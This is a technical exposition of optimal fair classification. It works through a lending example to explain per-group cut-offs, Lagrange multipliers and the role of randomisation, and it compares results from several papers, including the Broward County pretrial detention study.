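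Accuracy in the credit data falls only slightly, from 88.2% to 86.8%. But with more groups, the regions may have no point in common, and then no rule that distinguishes between applicants within every group can satisfy sufficiency exactly.

Combining ratio criteria with the earlier ones lowers accuracy much more. Jiang and Dobriban imposed demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality and equal precision together, each with a tolerance of 0.05. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on the COMPAS data and from 79% to 69% on census income data with five groups. An adjustment chosen with knowledge of the test outcomes did no better than 62% and 69%, so most of the loss comes from the criteria. On the census data, they also combined equal opportunity with both halves of sufficiency. Even with the tolerance doubled to 0.10, accuracy fell from 78% to about 57%.

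## Reading thresholds off the solution and comparing earlier results

Papers on optimal fair rules usually give one cut-off per group instead of a list of acceptance probabilities. The multiplier λ connects the two descriptions. It measures how many extra errors the fairness constraint causes per unit of reduction in the gap between the groups. Once the lender adds λ times each acceptance's effect on the gap to its expected errors, it can decide every cell separately, as it could with no fairness criterion.

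### From a price to a cut-off

Let G(f) be the gap between the groups under a rule f, meaning A's rate minus D's. For demographic parity it is an average over the whole population,

G(f) = E[f(X, Z)w(X, Z)],

where w is 1/p_A for people in A and −1/p_D for people in D. Instead of requiring G(f) = 0, let the lender minimise

error rate + λG(f) = P(Y = 1) + E[f(1 − 2η + λw)].

This sum is called the Lagrangian. Each acceptance probability again appears in its own term, so the lender accepts a person if 1 − 2η + λw is negative and rejects them if it is positive. If it is zero, the person is tied, and every acceptance probability gives the same total. Setting the expression to zero and solving for η gives a cut-off of 1/2 + λ/(2p_A) in group A and 1/2 − λ/(2p_D) in group D.

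For the 1,000 applicants the right price is λ = 0.08, which puts the cut-offs at 0.567 for A and 0.4 for D.

| Cell | Change in errors per acceptance | Charge for the gap | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.9 | −0.8 | +0.133 | −0.667 | accept |
| A, 0.6 | −0.2 | +0.133 | −0.067 | accept |
| A, 0.2 | +0.6 | +0.133 | +0.733 | reject |
| D, 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | accept |
| D, 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | tied |
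| D, 0.1 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 | reject |

With a multiplier of 0.08, each percentage point of gap counts as 0.8 errors per 1,000 applicants. Accepting one of the 600 people in A widens the gap by 0.167 points, which counts as 0.133 additional errors. Accepting one of the 400 people in D narrows it by 0.25 points, which offsets 0.2 errors.

The Lagrange multiplier determines five of the six cells, and the demographic parity equation determines the last one, giving the same 5/6 as the one-variable method.

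If a rule has no gap, its Lagrangian equals its error rate. The rule above has no gap and has the lowest Lagrangian of all rules, so it is optimal, meaning that no other rule without a gap can have a lower error rate.

The cut-off moves further in the smaller group. The two shifts cancel when weighted by group share, so the weighted average of the cut-offs is 0.6 × 0.567 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.5. This is the condition S = 1/2 from the one-variable method.

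Zeng and colleagues extend the derivation to other criteria. They call a gap linear if it has the form E[fw] with weights w that do not depend on the rule, and bilinear if, in addition, w = sη + b within each group for constants s and b. A bilinear gap gives each group a single cut-off, (1 + bλ)/(2 − sλ), as long as the denominator is positive. For true positive rates, w is η divided by the fraction of the population that is both in the group and positive (0.34 for A and 0.17 for D), with a minus sign for D. For false positive rates, w is 1 − η divided by the fraction that is both in the group and negative (0.26 for A and 0.23 for D), again with a minus sign for D.

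| Criterion | Cut-off in A | Cut-off in D | λ | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1/2 + λ/1.2 | 1/2 − λ/0.8 | 0.080 | 0.567 and 0.4 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.34/(0.68 − λ) | 0.17/(0.34 + λ) | 0.085 | 0.571 and 0.4 |
| Predictive equality | (0.26 + λ)/(0.52 + λ) | (0.23 − λ)/(0.46 − λ) | 0.077 | 0.564 and 0.4 |

D's cut-off is 0.4 in every row because the lender randomises in the same cell each time. A's cut-offs differ slightly, but all fall between its cells at 0.2 and 0.6, so the decisions in A are the same.

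The main theorem in the paper by Zeng and colleagues gives the correct cut-offs for demographic parity, but the corollary that lists the common cases mistakenly leaves out the 2 in the denominator. With λ = 0.08, the corollary's formula would give cut-offs of 0.633 and 0.3, and the lender would accept a third of A and three quarters of D.

In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) write the same cut-offs as log-odds, which many classifiers produce directly. In terms of odds, an applicant in A needs odds of repayment above 0.68/0.52, or about 1.31, and an applicant in D needs odds above 0.32/0.48, or about 0.67.

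### Finding the multiplier

To find λ, the lender solves the dual problem. For each λ, let g(λ) be the lowest possible value of the Lagrangian, which is

g(λ) = P(Y = 1) − E[max(0, 2η − 1 − λw)].

A rule without a gap has an error rate equal to its Lagrangian, so its error rate is at least g(λ) for every λ. The dual problem is to choose λ to maximise this lower bound.

| λ | Lower bound on errors per 1,000 | Gap under the rule that attains it |
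|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.0 | 41.7 points |
| 0.04 | 266.7 | 41.7 points |
| 0.08 | 283.3 | anything from 41.7 to −8.3 |
| 0.12 | 280.0 | anything from −8.3 to −41.7 |
| 0.20 | 246.7 | −41.7 points |

The highest bound, 283.3, equals the number of errors the best fair rule makes. This equality, called strong duality, holds for every linear programme that has an optimal solution. If a lender publishes λ = 0.08, anyone can therefore confirm with six subtractions that no rule satisfying demographic parity makes fewer errors.

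The slope of g at any λ is the gap under the rule that minimises the Lagrangian. As λ rises, each acceptance in A adds more to the Lagrangian and each acceptance in D adds less, so the gap never increases. Zeng and colleagues prove this for every linear gap. The lender can therefore find λ by bisection, raising it if the gap is positive and lowering it if the gap is negative.

When applicants are grouped into cells, the search may never find a λ whose cut-offs give equal selection rates. Just below λ = 0.08, A's selection rate is 41.7 percentage points above D's. Just above 0.08, it is 8.3 points below, because D's entire 0.4 cell goes from rejected to selected. A lender who tunes λ by trial and error will see the gap change sign without reaching zero. To equalise the rates, the lender has to set λ to 0.08 and randomise decisions within the tied cell.

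The dual problem has one unknown for each constraint, however many cells there are. Celis and colleagues use this to handle several groups and several rates together. They give each group's rate a lower and an upper limit, attach a multiplier to each rate, and show that the best multipliers solve a convex problem. Allowing a gap of up to δ changes the dual function only by subtracting |λ|δ.

### What each point of the gap costs

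In the example, the trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity is a straight line because extra tolerance always changes decisions in D's 0.4 cell. The error rate falls from 28.33% with no gap to 25.0% with a gap of 41.7 points. This is a fall of 3.33/41.7 = 0.08 points per point of gap, which equals the multiplier.

Because the line is straight, a lender that can put its own value on equality should either leave the gap as it is or close it completely. It should leave the gap if it would accept at most 0.7 extra errors to narrow it by one point, and close it if it would accept 0.9.

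Narrowing the gap by one more point usually adds more errors as the gap gets smaller. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 applicants belong to A and 600 to D, with the same proportions within each group. The lender then adds the fewest errors by first rejecting people from A's 0.6 cell, which adds 0.8 errors per point. Everyone in that cell has been rejected when the gap reaches 8.3 points. After that the lender has to accept people from D's 0.4 cell, which adds 1.2 errors per point, so closing the last fifth of the gap accounts for more than a quarter of the added errors. Zeng and colleagues prove that the lowest error rate is a convex function of the tolerance for every linear gap, so the number of errors added per point never falls as the constraint tightens.

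Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show that the total cost of a fairness constraint is the sum, over all changed decisions, of the distance between the person's score and the unconstrained cut-off. With equal costs, doubling this sum gives the number of added errors. Demographic parity changes 166.7 decisions at a distance of 0.1, which adds 33.3 errors. Fairness adds few errors when the people whose decisions change have scores close to 1/2. Sakata and Fukuchi base a training method on a similar formula, which gives the accuracy that a classifier regains as the tolerance grows. Their method learns features that give a better trade-off when the cut-offs are adjusted afterwards. A firm can then change the tolerance without retraining, for instance if a regulator tightens the rules.

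Multipliers for different criteria are not directly comparable, because a percentage point stands for a different number of people under each criterion. In D's 0.4 cell, one point corresponds to 4 acceptances for the selection rate, 4.25 for the true positive rate and 3.83 for the false positive rate. At 0.2 errors per acceptance, the multipliers are 0.080, 0.085 and 0.077.

### Ties under equalised odds

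Equalised odds has two gaps and therefore two multipliers, λ₁ for true positive rates and λ₂ for false positive rates. The lender accepts a person in A if

1 − 2η + λ₁η/0.34 + λ₂(1 − η)/0.26

is negative. The optimal multipliers are λ₁ = 0.34 and λ₂ = −0.26, and with these values the expression is 1 − 2η + η − (1 − η), which is zero for every η. Everyone in A is tied. In D the same multipliers give a cut-off of 0.415, so the lender accepts the 0.8 cell and rejects the other two.

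This happens because the best shared pair of rates lies below A's ROC curve, in the interior of the region that A can reach. The Lagrangian is linear over that region, so it can be minimised at an interior point only if it is constant. The Lagrange multipliers must therefore make the lender indifferent between accepting and rejecting each applicant in A.

The threshold form therefore gives no information about whom to accept in A. The rule is instead determined by the equations for the two rates, which leave some freedom because A has three acceptance probabilities. One extreme rule uses only A's top two cells. The other accepts 88.2% of the 0.9 cell, nobody from the 0.6 cell and 3.1% of the 0.2 cell. Every mixture of these two rules also makes 312.6 errors.

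The multipliers also show how many errors relaxing exact equality avoids. One point of A's true positive rate is 3.4 repayers, and one point of its false positive rate is 2.6 defaulters, so a tolerance on both rates at first avoids 6.0 errors per point, compared with 0.8 under demographic parity. The reduction per point starts to shrink at a tolerance of about 1.6 points, when A reaches its curve.

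### Who established what

Reducing the problem to one variable predates the work on cells. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues noted that the loss under equal opportunity is convex in the common true positive rate. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, used one-variable concavity to prove that the optimal rule is unique. In their setting, the rule selects which defendants to detain before trial, and the objective is to maximise the number of violent crimes prevented minus c times the number of people detained. With c = 1/2, this is the same as minimising errors.

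Their theorem assumes that the scores have a positive density everywhere from 0 to 1, so that no two people tie and no range of scores is empty. The optimal rule is then deterministic, with one cut-off per group, and unique, because the score of the next person to be selected falls continuously as the selection rate rises and so passes the break-even point only once. The scores of the 1,000 applicants violate the assumption, and when the groups are equal in size, many rules are optimal. They call the condition weak because a tiny amount of smoothing is enough to satisfy it. If D's 0.4 cell were spread evenly between 0.39 and 0.41, a cut-off of 0.393 would select the required 5/6 without randomising, though it would separate people whose chances of repaying were almost identical.

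For predictive equality, they use an exchange argument. Suppose a lender accepts people with a score of 0.6 while rejecting others in the same group with a score of 0.9. Replacing one applicant who scores 0.6 with four who score 0.9 removes 0.4 defaulters on average and adds 0.4, so the false positive rate stays the same. The lender gains three repayers on average.

Menon and Williamson instead measure unfairness by how accurately a person's group can be guessed from the decisions. If someone guesses that every accepted applicant belongs to A and every rejected applicant to D, then under the unconstrained rule they are wrong about 1/3 of A and 1/4 of D, an average of 29.2%. The gap in selection rates is always 1 minus twice this average, or 41.7 points here. The lender then minimises its own errors minus a multiple of the errors in guessing the group. The resulting cut-offs are constant within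 a group if the rule may use group membership, and otherwise vary with a person's features. The paper also shows that the problem is a linear programme when there are finitely many kinds of people, and that the trade-off is convex. However, it leaves the multiplier for the user to tune.

Celis and colleagues point out this omission, show how to compute the multipliers, and extend the approach to several constraints and to ratio criteria. Their theorem states that a deterministic rule, which accepts everyone above the cut-off, is optimal, but the proof overlooks ties. If the limits require a selection rate of 2/3 in each group, no deterministic rule for the 1,000 applicants meets them, because such rules can only produce rates in D that are multiples of 1/4.

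One way to deal with ties is to add a small penalty to the objective. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) adds (γ/2)E[f²] and solves the problem separately for each group with a fixed target. Strong duality holds as long as some constant acceptance probability strictly between 0 and 1 meets the constraints. The penalty turns the cut-off into a ramp, along which the acceptance probability rises from 0 to 1 as the score rises by γ/2. With γ = 0.1 and a target selection rate of 2/3, the ramp in D runs from 0.358 to 0.408. At a score of 0.4 the acceptance probability is 5/6, so the ramp gives the exact optimum without a separate step for ties.

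Zeng and colleagues covered most of these cases with one theorem, using the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. The lemma identifies the hypothesis test that detects an effect most often for a given rate of false alarms. Its general form shows how to maximise one weighted sum of decisions while holding others fixed: accept wherever the first weight exceeds a multiple of the others. For the lender, the first weight is 2η − 1, the accuracy gained per acceptance, and the second is w, the effect on the gap. The lemma gives the cut-offs directly for any tolerance. Equalised odds needed a separate and much longer argument.

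Their main results assume that the scores have densities, and an appendix treats the general case. An earlier report, *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022), covered demographic parity without that assumption by adding an explicit acceptance probability for people exactly at the cut-off. Agarwal and Deshpande, working at the same time, used no multipliers. Their description by fractions of each group gives the acceptance probability in the last cell directly, whereas a description by cut-offs requires a further equation to find it. They also pointed out that a lender loses accuracy if it refuses to randomise.

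For more than two classes, most earlier results, including that of Xian and Zhao, assumed continuous scores. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* drops this assumption and requires only a positive tolerance and the existence of a classifier that satisfies the criterion exactly. For the usual criteria, a classifier that always predicts the same class does so. The optimal rule adjusts each class's probability by an amount set by the multipliers, then picks the class with the highest result. It randomises only among classes tied for the highest result.

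The lender's problem is the two-class case. The classifier compares each applicant's adjusted probability of repayment with their probability of default. The adjustment subtracts λ/p_A = 0.133 for applicants in A and adds λ/p_D = 0.2 for applicants in D. For an applicant in D's 0.4 cell, both probabilities are then 0.6, which is the tie found above. The theorem does not specify how to divide tied people among the classes. For practical use, the paper adds an entropy term to the objective, which makes the acceptance probability a smooth function of the adjusted scores and removes the ties, but slightly reduces accuracy.

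| Work | Criteria | Assumptions | Form of the rule | Randomisation | Proof method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues (2016) | equal opportunity, equalised odds | known joint distribution | one cut-off per group, up to two for equalised odds | between the two cut-offs | geometry of ROC curves, one-variable convexity |
| Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) | demographic parity (also within strata), predictive equality | positive density of scores | one cut-off per group (and stratum), unique | none | exchange argument, one-variable concavity |
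| Menon and Williamson (2017) | demographic parity, equal opportunity, exact or approximate | multiplier given | cut-off varies with features, or by group if known | arbitrary at ties | separate minimisation for each person |
| Celis and colleagues (2018) | many rates at once, including ratios | no ties (unstated) | score plus a correction for each constraint | none | linear programming duality |
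| *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) | linear equations within each group | a constant rule meets the constraints | ramp in place of a cut-off | along the ramp | strong duality with a quadratic penalty |
| Zeng and colleagues (2024) | any linear gap, equalised odds | densities, dropped in an appendix | one cut-off per group if the gap is bilinear | at the cut-off, in the general case | generalised Neyman–Pearson lemma |
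| Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) | demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality | none on the scores | top fraction of each group | at most one cell per group | comparison of averages, one-variable convexity |
| *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) | demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds | positive tolerance, a feasible rule | class with the highest adjusted probability | among tied classes | Lagrangian duality |

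### The Broward County study

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated how much fairness constraints worsen decisions about detention before trial. They used records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica had compiled for its investigation of COMPAS. The outcome was whether a defendant was arrested for a violent crime within two years. The positive decision is detention, so a higher selection rate harms a group.

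The researchers trained their own risk model without using race, and it predicted slightly better than COMPAS. They assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. For each criterion, they found the cut-offs for each group that prevented the most violent crime, and compared the result with a single cut-off for everyone. The table gives averages over 100 random splits of the data.

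| Criterion | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees who would be released under a single cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Predictive equality | 7% | 14% |
| Demographic parity among defendants with similar records | 4% | 10% |

The last criterion groups defendants into four bands by number of prior convictions and requires equal detention rates among defendants in the same band. How much it worsens the best achievable result depends heavily on which factors count as legitimate grounds for different treatment. If every feature counts, the criterion does not restrict the court.

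The single cut-off, however, detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

These estimates are for one county and one detention rate, and they use arrests as a measure of crime. The authors warn that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods could make white defendants look less dangerous than they are, although they consider this less likely for violent crimes than for minor ones.

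### Do different cut-offs mean different standards?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues object that separate cut-offs treat equally risky people differently. A court that detained white defendants above a risk of 10% and black defendants above 20% would release a black defendant with a risk of 15% and detain a white defendant with the same risk. American courts would probably subject such a rule to strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the Equal Protection Clause. A single cut-off avoids this problem and prevents the most crime.

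They add that detention rates and false positive rates are a poor guide to the standard a court applies, since a single cut-off can produce different rates for two groups. This can happen even when the groups have the same average risk, if one has more people at the extremes.

The objection applies to the lender too. Under demographic parity, an applicant with a score of 0.5 would get a loan in D but not in A. Nobody in A has a score between 0.5 and 0.567, so no one in A loses a loan because of the higher cut-off. But 166.7 people in D get loans with a score of 0.4, which would not be enough in A.

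One reply is that everyone faces the same cut-off if the standard is a person's rank within their own group, since the lender accepts the top two thirds of each group. This reply is weaker where the decision is meant to prevent harm, because a person's rank within their group is a poor guide to how likely they are to commit a crime.

As a second reply, the same paper shows that a single cut-off does not guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose 20% of black and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and the court detains anyone with an estimated risk above 30%. A malicious official uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are correct on average for each group and each risk level, yet the court detains some black defendants and no white ones. The paper compares this to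 redlining, in which lenders judged applicants by neighbourhood alone and so turned away creditworthy minority applicants. Carelessness in choosing features can have the same effect. The lender's table would not reveal the problem, because a score is a true probability only given the information used to compute it.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also concede that their measure covers only the immediate effects of a decision. Lending more to a group that has long lacked investment might bring long-term benefits, and a university may want a diverse class instead of the best individual applicants. They suggest that a court can reduce the harm of errors while keeping one cut-off by collecting better data, raising the cut-off for everyone, or replacing detention with supervision in the community.

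## Deciding whether to allow random decisions

A lender may dislike rejecting people at random. If it has no fairness criterion to meet, it can avoid this without losing accuracy. Under a fairness criterion, a lender that refuses to randomise may lose no accuracy, or it may lose all the accuracy that the scores provide.

### Agarwal and Deshpande's two-feature example

Agarwal and Deshpande illustrate the cost with a population in which a person's features take one of only two values, x₁ or x₂. Scaled up to 800 people, it looks like this:

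| Cell | People | Would repay | Would default | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, x₁ | 400 | 300 | 100 | 0.75 |
| D, x₁ | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| D, x₂ | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

With no fairness criterion, the lender accepts everyone in A and rejects everyone in D's x₂ cell. It makes 100 errors in D's x₁ cell whether it accepts or rejects the people there. In total it makes 200 errors, an error rate of 1/4.

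Without randomising, the lender can satisfy demographic parity only by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone. Everyone in A has the same features, so A's selection rate can only be 0 or 1, and D's must match it. Either way the lender makes 400 errors, an error rate of 1/2, which is no better than deciding every case by coin toss.

If the lender may randomise, it can accept a random half of A, everyone in D's x₁ cell and nobody in its x₂ cell, so that both groups have a selection rate of 1/2. In A, 50 of the people it accepts default and 150 of those it rejects would have repaid. With the 100 errors in D, that makes 300 errors, an error rate of 3/8. No other common selection rate does better, because the averaged score S is 0.625 for rates below 1/2 and 0.375 for rates above it. Parity therefore adds 1/8 to the error rate with randomisation, compared with 1/4 without it.

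### When randomising matters

For the 1,000 applicants, the difference is larger. A deterministic rule can only produce selection rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in A, and 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 in D. Only 0 and 1 appear in both lists, so a deterministic rule can achieve exact parity only by accepting or rejecting everyone. Accepting everyone is the better choice, but its error rate is 49.0%, compared with 28.33% for the best randomised rule.

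Two deterministic rules come close to parity. One accepts the top two cells in each group, which selects 66.7% of A and 75% of D. The other accepts only the top cell in each group, which selects 33.3% of A and 25% of D. Each rule makes 290 errors (29.0%) and leaves a gap of 8.3 percentage points between the groups' selection rates.

*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) explains where such gaps come from. Suppose the lender cannot tell apart the people who make up a fraction m of a group, and a randomised rule accepts each of them with probability f. The paper proves that any deterministic substitute can get some rate wrong by at least m times the smaller of f and 1 − f. D's 0.4 cell makes up half of D, and the optimal rule accepts 5/6 of it, so the bound is 1/2 × 1/6, or 8.3 points. The first of the two rules above is off by exactly this much.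 *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) finds the same cause in a wider class of performance measures, where the advantage of randomised rules depends on how much of the population has the same score.

Randomising therefore matters less as scores become finer. Suppose the lender finds a feature that splits D's 0.4 cell into 20 kinds of ten people each, all with scores very close to 0.4. By accepting 17 of the 20 kinds, it makes about 284 errors and leaves a gap of 0.8 percentage points. Exact parity without randomising still requires accepting or rejecting everyone, because D's rate changes in steps of 2.5 points and can't equal 1/3 or 2/3. Requiring exact equality can therefore make randomisation look far more valuable than it is. With continuous scores, the benefit of randomising disappears if the lender must equalise only one rate, but remains under equalised odds.

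Randomising also doesn't give exact parity in practice. If the lender tosses a separate coin for each of the 200 people in D's 0.4 cell, the number accepted varies around 166.7 with a standard deviation of 5.3, or 1.3 percentage points of D's selection rate. Drawing lots for exactly 167 places brings the gap in selection rates below 0.1 points.

### Objections to deciding by lot

Refusing a random 33 of the 200 people in D's 0.4 cell conflicts with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. It also makes refusals hard to explain. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) notes that American credit law requires lenders to justify denying a loan.

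Their survey suggests that the public shares this discomfort. They asked 358 Americans what should happen when two equally good models disagree about someone, in settings from tax audits to tumour detection. Choosing the outcome at random was the least popular option, and leaving it to a human expert was the most popular. The lender's case is somewhat different because its applicants are tied on a single true score, so an expert who could tell them apart would be using information that should be part of the score.

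A second objection is that the same person can get a different answer by asking again. Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge this limitation, and Cotter and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that randomly lets through 1% of spam. A spammer can get a message through by sending it hundreds of times.

Repeated applications would undermine parity as well. If every rejected applicant applies once more and the lender tosses a new coin, people in D's 0.4 cell get a loan with probability 35/36. D's selection rate rises to 73.6%, while A's stays at 66.7% because nobody in A faces a coin toss. With more attempts, the rule approaches the deterministic one that accepts the whole cell, makes 290 errors and leaves a gap of 8.3 points.

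Some philosophers regard lotteries as fair in themselves. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on John Broome's theory of claims. On this theory, if two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one overrides the other's claim, whereas a lottery gives each a chance. Broome adds that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have a smaller chance rather than none. Jain and colleagues also argue that because scores are uncertain, always choosing the top scorers repeats the same mistakes about the same people.

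This argument supports more randomisation than parity requires, and of a different kind. The lender's optimal rule gives every applicant in D's 0.4 cell the same chance, but gives applicants in A's 0.2 cell no chance. A lottery closer to Broome's idea might accept each applicant with a probability equal to their score. It would make 342 errors and fail demographic parity, with selection rates of 56.7% and 42.5%. The argument is also about scarce goods, whereas the lending example sets no limit on the number of loans.

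### Does chance decide only a few cases?

The optimal rule needs at most one fractional cell under a single criterion, but this only partly answers these objections, because that cell can hold many people. D's 0.4 cell holds 200 of the 1,000 applicants, so half of group D faces a lottery and no one outside it does. In the two-feature example, half the population faces one. Under equalised odds, the lender's best rules leave at least 400 of the 600 people in A to chance. If D's 0.4 cell splits into 20 kinds of applicant, only ten people need to face a lottery under parity. The answer is therefore strongest when scores are fine-grained, but the lender also gains least from randomising in that case.

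The usual method for equalised odds makes matters worse by giving everyone between two cut-offs the same chance. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, applied it to the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues studied. Two white borrowers each had a 50% chance of a loan, although one was 6.6 times as likely to default as the other. A third, only 1.03 times as likely to default as the riskier of the two, had no chance. Replacing the flat 50% with a probability that rises smoothly with the score changed accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points. The smooth probability removes the sudden jumps, but decisions for people between the cut-offs are still random.

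### Replacing the coin with a fixed rule

The lender can deal with repeated applications by making one random draw for each person and keeping the result on file. Cotter and colleagues study hashing, which does this without a file. A fixed formula turns each applicant's data into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the lender accepts the applicant if the number is at most their acceptance probability. The same data always produce the same decision.

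In their experiments on six datasets, hashing closely reproduced the rates of the randomised rules. The simpler method of accepting everyone whose acceptance probability exceeds 1/2 did badly on three of the six. On data about law students, it shifted the sum of four true positive rates by 0.099 on new cases, compared with 0.001 for hashing. For the lender, the simpler method would accept everyone in D's 0.4 cell, because their acceptance probability is 5/6. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* similarly picks the most probable class when decisions must be deterministic, which may reduce accuracy or fairness.

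Hashing needs something that differs between applicants, such as a customer number. If it uses details that applicants can change, they can alter one slightly and apply again, just as a spammer can add a space to a message. Hashing also does not resolve the first objection, since two people with the same chance of repaying still get different decisions. Cotter and colleagues credit Nathan Srebro with the remark that replacing a random choice with an arbitrary one is not necessarily an improvement.

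Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) make this criticism precise in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* by proving that hashing can treat similar people almost as differently as separate coin tosses would. They also examine drawing one random number for the whole population and accepting everyone whose acceptance probability is at least that number. This treats similar people similarly, but makes the group rates less reliable. The lender would accept all of D's 0.4 cell with probability 5/6 and reject all of it with probability 1/6, so D's selection rate would be either 75% or 25% instead of the required 66.7%.

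Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that usually gives similar people the same random number. It cannot help with a cell of indistinguishable people, because they would all get the same number. For this population, the lender can achieve exact parity and treat identical people identically only by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone.

A fixed rule can also do more harm than random decisions when many lenders use it. Suppose three lenders apply the optimal rule. If they draw separately, all three reject a given person in D's 0.4 cell with probability 1/216, which amounts to about one person in the cell. If they share one hashing formula and the same customer data, all three reject the same 33 people. Jain and colleagues call this systemic exclusion, and it is one of their main reasons for favouring randomisation.

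### Allowing a gap instead

A tolerance can remove the need for chance, but only if it is wide enough to admit a useful deterministic rule.

| Tolerance on selection rates | Fewest errors without randomising | Fewest errors with randomising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490.0 | 283.3 |
| 5 points | 490.0 | 279.3 |
| 8.3 points | 290.0 | 276.7 |
| 20 points | 290.0 | 267.3 |
| 41.7 points | 250.0 | 250.0 |

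A tolerance of 5 points does nothing for a lender that refuses to randomise, while 8.3 points closes most of the difference.

Even then the decisions may remain arbitrary. At 8.3 points, two deterministic rules tie for best, one accepting 700 people and the other 300. They disagree about the 400 applicants in A's 0.6 cell and D's 0.4 cell. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. An audit comparing only errors and the size of the gap could not tell the two rules apart. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites earlier research showing that conclusions about group fairness can mislead for this reason.

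*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports studies in which fairness constraints increased multiplicity, though combining several models can reduce it without giving up fairness. The lender's case fits the first finding, since the lender had a single optimal rule before adopting a criterion. Tossing a coin for each applicant to choose between the two rules would restore exact parity, with selection rates of 50%. But it would leave 400 people to chance, twice as many as the optimal rule does, and make 6.7 more errors.

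Another option is to settle disagreements in the person's favour. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies a tool that Catalan prisons use to predict reoffending, with data on 17,500 releases. Similarly accurate models agreed much more often than in the worst case. Where they still disagree, the paper proposes giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of them assigns. The lender could likewise accept anyone whom either of the two rules accepts, which amounts to using the rule that accepts 700 people. This gives every member of a cell the same answer and makes 6.7 more errors than the randomised optimum, but the lender can do it only if the law allows D's selection rate to exceed A's by 8.3 points.

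How much such conflicts matter also depends on the people who use the predictions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier research had rarely tested whether conflicting model outputs change people's final decisions.

### Moving the randomness into the data

Agarwal and Deshpande also consider a regulator that wants decisions made by others to be fair. The regulator recodes people's data before releasing them to, say, a recruitment agency, which sees only the codes. They call the recoding a fair representation if every rule built on the codes satisfies the fairness criterion, even a rule chosen by a user who is trying to be unfair. They measure the accuracy lost by recoding as the difference in error rate between the best rule on the codes and the best fair rule on the original data. They state in Theorem 5 that demographic parity has a fair representation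 that loses no accuracy by this measure.

The construction reuses the breaks from the one-variable method. The regulator ranks each group by score, cuts both rankings at every break, and gives the same code to people in the same slice. Where a break falls inside a cell, the regulator assigns the cell's members to the slices at random. This produces five codes for the 1,000 applicants.

| Code | Fraction of each group | From A | From D | Would repay |
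|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 150 with score 0.9 | 100 with score 0.8 | 86% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 50 with score 0.9 | 33.3 with score 0.4 | 70% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 200 with score 0.6 | 133.3 with score 0.4 | 52% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 50 with score 0.2 | 33.3 with score 0.4 | 28% |
| 5 | 25.0% | 150 with score 0.2 | 100 with score 0.1 | 16% |

Each code covers the same fraction of both groups, so all 32 ways of accepting some codes and rejecting the others satisfy parity. A lender that wants accuracy accepts codes 1, 2 and 3, where most people would repay, and makes the optimal 283.3 errors. The lender's own rule is deterministic. The regulator already randomises when it assigns the codes, so letting the lender randomise too would not reduce its errors. However, 600 people now receive a random code, and chance affects the final decision for only 200 of them.

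Two codes would be enough to prove the theorem. The regulator could run the optimal fair rule itself and release only "accept" or "reject". A user could follow these labels, reverse them or ignore them, and the selection rates would be equal in every case. But five codes also suit lenders with different costs. A lender that needs a repayment rate above 60%, for example, can accept codes 1 and 2 and still have the best fair rule for its purpose.

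Theorem 6 gives the same result for predictive equality. The regulator cuts the rankings so that each slice contains equal fractions of the two groups' defaulters, and the best rule on the codes makes the optimal 272.8 errors. These codes do not guarantee equal selection rates, so the regulator must choose the criterion in advance.

It must also withhold the original data, because a lender that could see group membership alongside the codes could reject everyone in D. The codes also hide differences that matter for other decisions. Code 2 combines people in A who repay 90% of the time with people in D who repay 40% of the time, so a lender that set interest rates by code would charge them the same rate.

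Sharma, Bhattacharyya, Deshpande et al. (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, are more critical of the goal of making every later classifier fair. They argue that it forces the groups' distributions to be nearly identical, which they call absurd, and they cite impossibility results for data that must serve several prediction tasks. They ask only that the most accurate classifier be fair, however false positives and false negatives are weighted. They look for distributions with this property, rather than codes, and choose the one closest to the original. This search is intractable in general, but they give efficient methods for some standard families, such as normal distributions.

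## When the rule may not use group membership

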